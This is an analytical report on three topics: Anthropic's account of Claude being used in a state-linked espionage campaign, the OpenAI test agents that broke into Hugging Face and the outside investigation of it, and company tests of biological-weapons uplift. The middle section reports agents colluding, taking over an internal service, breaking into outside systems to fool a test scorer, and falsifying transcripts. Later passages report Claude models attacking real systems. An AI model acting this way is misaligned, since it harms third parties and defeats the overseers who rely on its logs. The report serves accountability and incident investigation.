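| Hours during the attack | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Hours including building the software | 38 | 202 | 16% |

All four percentages are accurate, so a headline could call the invented attack 90% autonomous while a sceptic could say that people made most of the decisions. The model's share of actions is also easy to inflate. If the model does everything twice, it carries out 1,800 actions and its share rises to 95%, although people have as much control as before. A model that follows false leads, as Claude did, raises its share in the same way.

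Anthropic based its estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". That sounds closest to counting actions, but the company didn't publish totals or say what counted as one action. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation, and didn't explain how people checked the results.

Two worked examples in the full report allow a rough calculation of Claude's share of the work, measured by time. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Depending on how these ranges are paired, Claude's share was between 86% and 99%. That is compatible with Anthropic's figure, but Anthropic chose the examples, and they leave out the time it took to build the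 software.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would make its share of the labour ten elevenths, or about 91%. That figure depends on how fast Anthropic assumes a hypothetical human team would have worked.

Anthropic also cited the speed of Claude's activity. Its web post originally said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which means the original rate was at least hundreds of times too high. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person to have typed each request, but it doesn't show that the model was making the decisions, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second.

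DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises a related objection from several researchers, who think AI agents can't yet carry out multi-step tasks without people and don't automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene.

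Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude would have cooperated so readily. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking Ars Technica why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when other people struggle to get the same help. This misreads the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it agreed to. Claude could have refused half the attackers' requests and still have done 90% of the work that got done. Tentler's broader suspicion is reasonable, because legitimate security testers do run into refusals. Anthropic says the attackers lied about who they were and hid the purpose of each task. Without the prompts, nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether that would have been enough to get Claude to cooperate.

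Klein's description was more modest than the headline figure. He called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Claude listed what it had found about a target, then waited for a person to review the list before continuing.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic paper (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of the victim's records, but that a person directed the final copying of data to the attackers' machine. The database example in the November report lists the download among "Claude's autonomous actions" and says a person only approved what to take. The two passages may describe different victims, or the same step in different words. Either way, the number of autonomous steps could depend on which account is used.

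Anthropic's figure is therefore most believable as a rough estimate of the share of routine steps Claude carried out. It is much weaker evidence that people were unimportant to the attack, since they chose the targets, built the system and approved each escalation.

### Who was behind it

Most of Anthropic's evidence for attribution (the judgement of who was responsible for an attack) came out after the report, in Klein's interview and Graham's testimony.

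Both men mentioned the operators' working hours, which were mostly nine to six, with lunch breaks, weekends off and time off for Chinese holidays. Regular hours suggest that the operators had jobs but don't identify their employer, and several other countries share China's time zone. The holidays are better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't said which ones they were, so nobody can check the dates against a calendar. A careful group from elsewhere could also imitate a Chinese work schedule.

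The targets matched what Klein thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. That is some evidence, but many other spies would also be interested in large technology companies and foreign governments. The best evidence is probably that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Graham also cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its location. Other security companies could check these claims against their own records if they had the network addresses and the names of the earlier groups, but Anthropic published neither. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

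Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where the company was likely to notice them, when they could use private models of their own. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted the US government to see what they could do, which would explain the choice of Claude and still be consistent with Chinese state responsibility. Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers wanted the best technology available. Anthropic has since reported several other sophisticated groups using Claude, including one that it links to Russian state espionage, so the choice now seems less strange.

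A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report that DeepLearning.AI relays. This general statement of policy doesn't address any of the evidence.

Anthropic also had an interest in attributing the campaign to China. At the hearing, Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips away from China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. By September 2026 the company was attributing the campaign to a "suspected state-sponsored" group. It uses "suspected" for other groups in the same document, so the word may reflect house style rather than a loss of confidence. Chinese state sponsorship is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the most important evidence.

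### Whether it was the first

Anthropic's claim that the campaign was a first depends on how it defines the category. Three months earlier, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort the owners, calling it a large-scale operation. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company saying that the criminal let Claude make "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the ransom demands.

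In November, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier extortion case and were involved much less often in the espionage campaign. But it also wrote that people still made the strategic decisions in the espionage campaign. That campaign may well have been more autonomous as measured by the number of steps between human interventions, but the extortion case may have been more autonomous in the kind of decisions Claude made. Anthropic's claim holds only under the first measure, which it didn't publish for either case.

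Researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. That was an experiment, so it doesn't contradict the "first documented" claim. Volexity and OpenAI had both reported hackers with suspected links to China using language models, apparently with less autonomy. The claim also covers only published reports, so another group may have done the same thing earlier without anyone noticing or announcing it.

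### Repetition and confirmation

Other organisations have since cited the campaign without independently confirming it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) referred to a "partially autonomous" Chinese operation, but the committee took this from Anthropic's report. At the hearing, Josh Brecheen, a subcommittee chairman, said the attack showed that complex campaigns can now run with "little to no human interaction", although Anthropic had described people approving each escalation. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified beside Graham, referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" without vouching for the account himself.

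Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is an entry in a public catalogue of malware research, filed under the name GTG-1002. It records that the report exists and links to it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches included some of Anthropic's data on AI-enabled attacks, which came from accounts Anthropic had banned. Congress, Malpedia and Verizon all relied on Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm its account.

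Guru and colleagues filled one gap in the November report. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and mapped each one to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics. That was well above the median of 16 techniques but not exceptional, since several accounts that the researchers considered low-risk used more than 30.

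The researchers nevertheless gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, arguing that it stood out for using an AI agent to link many stages of an attack. They point out that ATT&CK has no code for this. They may be right, but without a code, the standard catalogue can't be used to check the most important claim about the case. The score can't confirm the claim either, because Anthropic designed it, Claude grades part of it, and it gives extra points for using agentic tools such as Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts had misused.

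Anthropic's account of the campaign has become more plausible as a description of what AI agents can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But those were newer models, and their abilities can't show what Claude did for the attackers ten months earlier.

### Misuse reports since then

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives outsiders more details they can use. Published in September, it covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and attempts to copy Anthropic's models. In a case about fake dating apps, the company lists a network address, a server and the technical names of the apps, which anyone who runs an app store or a corporate network can search for. Anthropic also published indicators like these for several of the hacking cases.

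Some cases also have a second source. Anthropic links one espionage group to Russia and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Microsoft had already reported in July 2026 on a method the group used to steal data and deliver malware, so its researchers would be well placed to notice if Anthropic had misunderstood the attacks. In another case, about Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic, the tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative project. Anthropic says the project also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

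Anthropic's claims about copying have the most outside support. It accused seven Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. OpenAI had complained of similar activity since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of such attempts in 2026. In the week that Anthropic's report came out, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, but matching accounts from three competitors and a government are much stronger evidence than one company's account. They don't confirm Anthropic's numbers for each Chinese company.

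The improvement is uneven. In the case most like GTG-1002, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, went after roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic gives their likely city and names a company where one of them had an internship, but it doesn't list indicators or name the victims. The case also complicates attribution. Anthropic now writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI lets individuals do what once took a state. In November 2025 it had stressed how sophisticated and well-resourced GTG-1002 was.

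Anthropic has also become more precise in describing autonomy, but not in measuring it. It describes a range, from people who used Claude as a coding assistant to systems that attacked several victims for days with little supervision. It warns that greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. But when it writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work" in one large theft of access tokens, it again doesn't specify what it counted. Its estimates of uplift are also weak, because nobody observed the same criminals working without AI.

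Anthropic still decides which cases to publish, and it describes them as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are. Anthropic says it publishes them because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, though it was also preparing its share sale at the time, as WDBO reported.

Defenders can now use some of what Anthropic publishes, and researchers can check parts of several cases against other people's records. Neither group can check how much of an attack the AI carried out, because that evidence is in the developer's logs. For a single intrusion, Anthropic could publish the number of actions Claude took, the number of messages people sent and the decisions each made, along with its rules for counting. It could then let an outside group read the logs and repeat the count. METR has already spent 11 weeks working with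 Anthropic's internal research data, so a similar arrangement for one closed case should be feasible.

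## The Hugging Face intrusion and how outsiders investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, which makes this an agent incident, meaning one in which models act without authorisation. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, by contrast, people chose the targets. The Hugging Face case matters here because outsiders examined OpenAI's records, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

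### From the break-in to the reports

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal software service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

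Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

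On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and the investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison also reports that Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

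The evidence for who carried out the intrusion is much better than in the espionage case. Two companies with separate records found the same credentials, the same server name and the same online storage account. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to accept blame for someone else's attack.

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report of 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026).

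### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the outside investigation worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, so they spent six days there in all.

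The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that talked to the attackers without joining them. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the main message board. In total the investigators had around 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

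To check how complete the records were, they then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had only OpenAI's word that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

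Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, the transcripts hold about two billion words, which would take one person some 65 years to read full-time. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators valued it at roughly $400,000. METR took no payment.

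The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues report that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another reading agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught no deliberate lies by the reading agents, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any.

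People made mistakes too. Until their third visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of an agent's name, usually that of the most important coordinator on the board. They would have published that error if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

### Scale, motive and concealment

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

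The outside report differs from OpenAI's on the agents' motive. ExploitGym asks an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks soon worked out the flags another way. But they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

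OpenAI wrote in its report, published the same day, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The outsiders' explanation is more convincing for most of the agents, because an answer key is little use to an agent that already has the flag and thinks its task is impossible. But OpenAI may be right about some of them, because early on agents asked each other for test material hosted on Hugging Face, and one later read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

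The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better would help. If they were trying to deceive whatever was grading them, they might do so even in a test with no answers to steal.

The agents' written reasoning in the transcripts also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Fortune (2026) had suggested on 29 July that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. That was a reasonable guess from Hugging Face's account, since a victim's logs record an intruder's actions but not its reasons.

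The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. This is still worrying because transcripts are the main evidence in this kind of investigation, and a skilful forgery would be hard to spot. The count is probably low, since the AI search that produced it missed some forgeries the investigators knew about. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

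### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period to be investigated. Fortune gave that period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say it began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

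The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would work. It also did not cover the company's response, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June, the part most embarrassing to OpenAI, comes from OpenAI itself. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the company's findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

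OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Disclosing redactions is useful because readers learn that something is missing even when they can't see what.

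Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators will face this pressure as long as they need an invitation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

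### How other incidents became public

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest case was from April. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and told the victims on 27 July.

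In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Another case became public on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | From May 2026 | A team saw activity around 26 May | August | OpenAI |
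| OpenAI agents' control of the shared service | 26 June to early July | 5 July | August | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role public on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests | Before August | By 4 August | 4 August | UK AISI |

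Once the companies knew that their models had broken into someone else's systems, they disclosed it fairly quickly. OpenAI took a day, and Anthropic took six days for its first three cases. Most of the delay came before the companies noticed the break-ins. The January break-in went undiscovered for at least six months.

OpenAI was slower to disclose the incidents inside its own network. It knew on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal system, but the public didn't learn of this until at least a month later, after the Hugging Face attack had made the subject public. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have learned what happened.

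Outsiders can't rely on victims to report intrusions either. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

### How many incidents there were

A list of disclosed incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave. Calculating that rate requires the total number of incidents, including undetected ones, and the number of runs in which one could have occurred, which companies rarely publish.

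Anthropic reported that its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that six of them involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the January break-in. The first denominator was therefore wrong, and Anthropic discovered this only because it was gathering material for METR, an outside organization, to review.

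The UK tests produced a very different rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates measure different things. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and counted actions that went beyond the test's intended scope, while Anthropic counted break-ins.

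After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate, because 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

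Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the wider search works. If each incident is equally likely to be caught, a search that misses half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that misses a fifth would do so about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it ran the search, which made the test easier to pass.

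METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the report. Forty-four is a minimum, and nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing the number of runs. Ranking companies by disclosed incidents would be misleading, because the company that searched hardest would probably look the most dangerous.

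### METR's proposal and the Anthropic investigation

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the most serious ones.

An investigation should first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and check whether the company's planned fix addresses that cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months,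 and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind, as a comparison with METR's list shows.

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
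| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Retraining without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears (for the deepest investigations) | None, for the same reason |

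OpenAI had a good reason to lock the research model away after its agents' intrusion. As a result, though, the investigators could read what the agents had done but couldn't test how they would act next time.

METR's terms at Anthropic look broader. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic announced it on 9 September, so the first eight weeks would have ended around early November. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on these incidents, but one may still exist, because the list also omits the August report on Hugging Face. METR's 5 November study of Anthropic's research pace is separate, as The Indian Express notes.

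METR's findings could settle whether Anthropic's own assessment of its first three incidents is right. The company wrote in July that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. That explanation is plausible for the internal research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four separate runs. The model eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

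## What the companies' own tests say about biological weapons

Companies rely on tests when they say their models give little help with biological weapons, and they run most of the tests on their strongest models themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. It lists "None" for six other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI had run one, but in 2024 and on a much older model.

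### From a threat model to a verdict

A developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might do the harm and what AI could change for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines two for chemical and biological weapons, each with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

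Anthropic has also put rough odds on the novel-weapons threat. According to thezvi, its August 2026 risk report gives each capable group a 1 to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The totals thezvi reports range 400-fold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. thezvi objects that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, which is what the tests are meant to measure.

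Knowledge tests are the cheapest to run, but models now score too high on them for the results to be reassuring. On a set of virology questions that include images, experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. A low score would be good evidence that a model can't help much with making a biological weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it can, because knowing the answers is only part of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on a test of unusual biological knowledge, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of its questions. Anthropic admitted that it didn't know what score should count as a pass, and later dropped the test.

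In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and grade what they receive. More than a dozen did this with Mythos Preview, using a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median grade was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, the lower threshold, and would treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2, the higher one.

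In the most direct test, an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Anthropic's specialists then write up all the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

### The meaning of "cannot rule out"

A trial with few participants can only narrow the model's effect to a range. Suppose the model's help becomes dangerous when it doubles people's scores. These invented results show what a developer could honestly conclude.

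| Likely range of the true effect | Where the range lies | Honest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.6 times | Entirely below the danger line | The model does not give dangerous uplift |
| 1.3 to 3.0 times | On both sides of the line | Dangerous uplift cannot be ruled out |
| 2.4 to 4.1 times | Entirely above the line | The model gives dangerous uplift |

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and act on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology under its safety framework. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and described the classification as a precaution.

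Anthropic had made a similar decision in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of ASL-3, a level aimed mainly at the risk of people with modest resources acquiring chemical or biological weapons. It chose these safeguards because it could not rule out uplift at that level from the results reported in its *System card* (2025).

Neither company claimed to have shown that its model gives dangerous uplift, so citing these decisions as proof overstates what the companies said. The decisions are still informative because both companies accepted restrictions on their own products. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that professional biologists can't yet use Claude Fable 5 for research, because the model passes virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to another model, Opus 5. Since the restrictions make the product less useful, the caution is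 less likely to be only for show.

A smaller trial gives a wider range of plausible results, which makes danger harder both to rule out and to prove. A company therefore has a reason to test well if it must add safeguards unless it can rule out danger, but it is better off with a small trial if it has to act only once danger is proven.

### What the trials found

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. The participants were 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out that GPT-4 helped. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result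 doesn't show how much current models would help.

Anthropic's recent trials require much more of participants. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders mark the protocol against a list that includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. In the Mythos Preview trial, participants used a version of the model without safeguards.

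| Model | People with the model | People with only the internet | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | The same 6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | None (5 runs) | The same 6 | 4.0 |

Anthropic decided in advance that it would count as an important warning if Opus 4.5 more than doubled the internet-only group's average score, or if the protocols averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The model raised the score by a factor of 1.97. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, so the internet-only group must have averaged about 0.339, and doubling that would have taken 0.678. On the 96-point marking scheme that Anthropic describes for its next trial, the shortfall is about one point per person. If one member of the internet-only group had scored five or six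 points lower, Opus 4.5 would have exceeded the threshold. A trial of 21 people is too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2.1.

Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have triggered the 2025 warning, but by then Anthropic had adopted a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8 and dropped the doubling test. Anthropic had also treated the Opus 4.5 trial as evidence about ASL-4, the next level up, but it treated the Mythos Preview trial as evidence about known weapons. It was already applying safeguards for those, so the result changed very little.

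Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that its bars were very conservative and might change, and a protocol with four fatal errors won't work as written. But outsiders can't tell whether the company chose the new bar before or after it saw the Mythos Preview results, and an advance commitment is worth much less if the company can change it afterwards.

The other numbers are another reason not to rely heavily on any one trial. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. Chance or the tighter schedule may have contributed, since the Opus 4.6 group had to fit the same 16 hours of work into three days instead of four. Anthropic also gives the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8 in one card and 5.6 in the next. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests, though from only five runs, that the trial measures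 what the model can write more than what it can teach someone.

Anthropic ran a separate trial for novel weapons. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group with only internet access for this trial. The graders found the results similar to those from earlier models.

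### Why Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not

Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passes the CB-1 threshold, but thinks the model can give specific, usable information, so it applies the safeguards anyway. Its reasoning was much the same in 2025.

Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 because it is weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. The experts who tested it complained that it preferred elaborate plans to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and developed users' bad ideas instead of challenging them. This part of the case is fairly convincing because METR, an outside group, saw similar faults in a different field when it gave an early version of the model a machine-learning problem.

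The wording of the threshold is a bigger problem. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the groups that CB-2 describes, since they make almost everyone more productive. It said it had meant something larger, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the original definition of CB-2, but judged that the model did not cross that threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August the company had changed the definition, so that a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

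The old wording was too broad, and Anthropic announced the problem before it changed the text. thezvi accepts that the new version describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. thezvi also argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a crossing shouldn't count, because advance commitments exist for exactly those cases.

Anthropic has also become less sure of its verdict. In June it called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and in September it held that judgement "with some uncertainty" for Claude Fable 5.1. In 2025, similar doubt about a lower threshold led the company to act as if its model had reached it. With CB-2, the official answer remains "not crossed" despite the doubt. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, since the filters on Fable 5.1 already block or divert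 much biology work, including work that someone designing a novel weapon would need. But the verdicts alone don't show that Anthropic resolved its doubts in opposite directions.

### What a reader can check

Readers can compare Anthropic's system cards to find where a threshold changed or a model nearly reached one. But people outside the company can't repeat the trials, because Anthropic doesn't publish the tasks or the marking schemes. It has good reason to withhold them, since a list of every error that would ruin a dangerous procedure would also help someone carry it out correctly.

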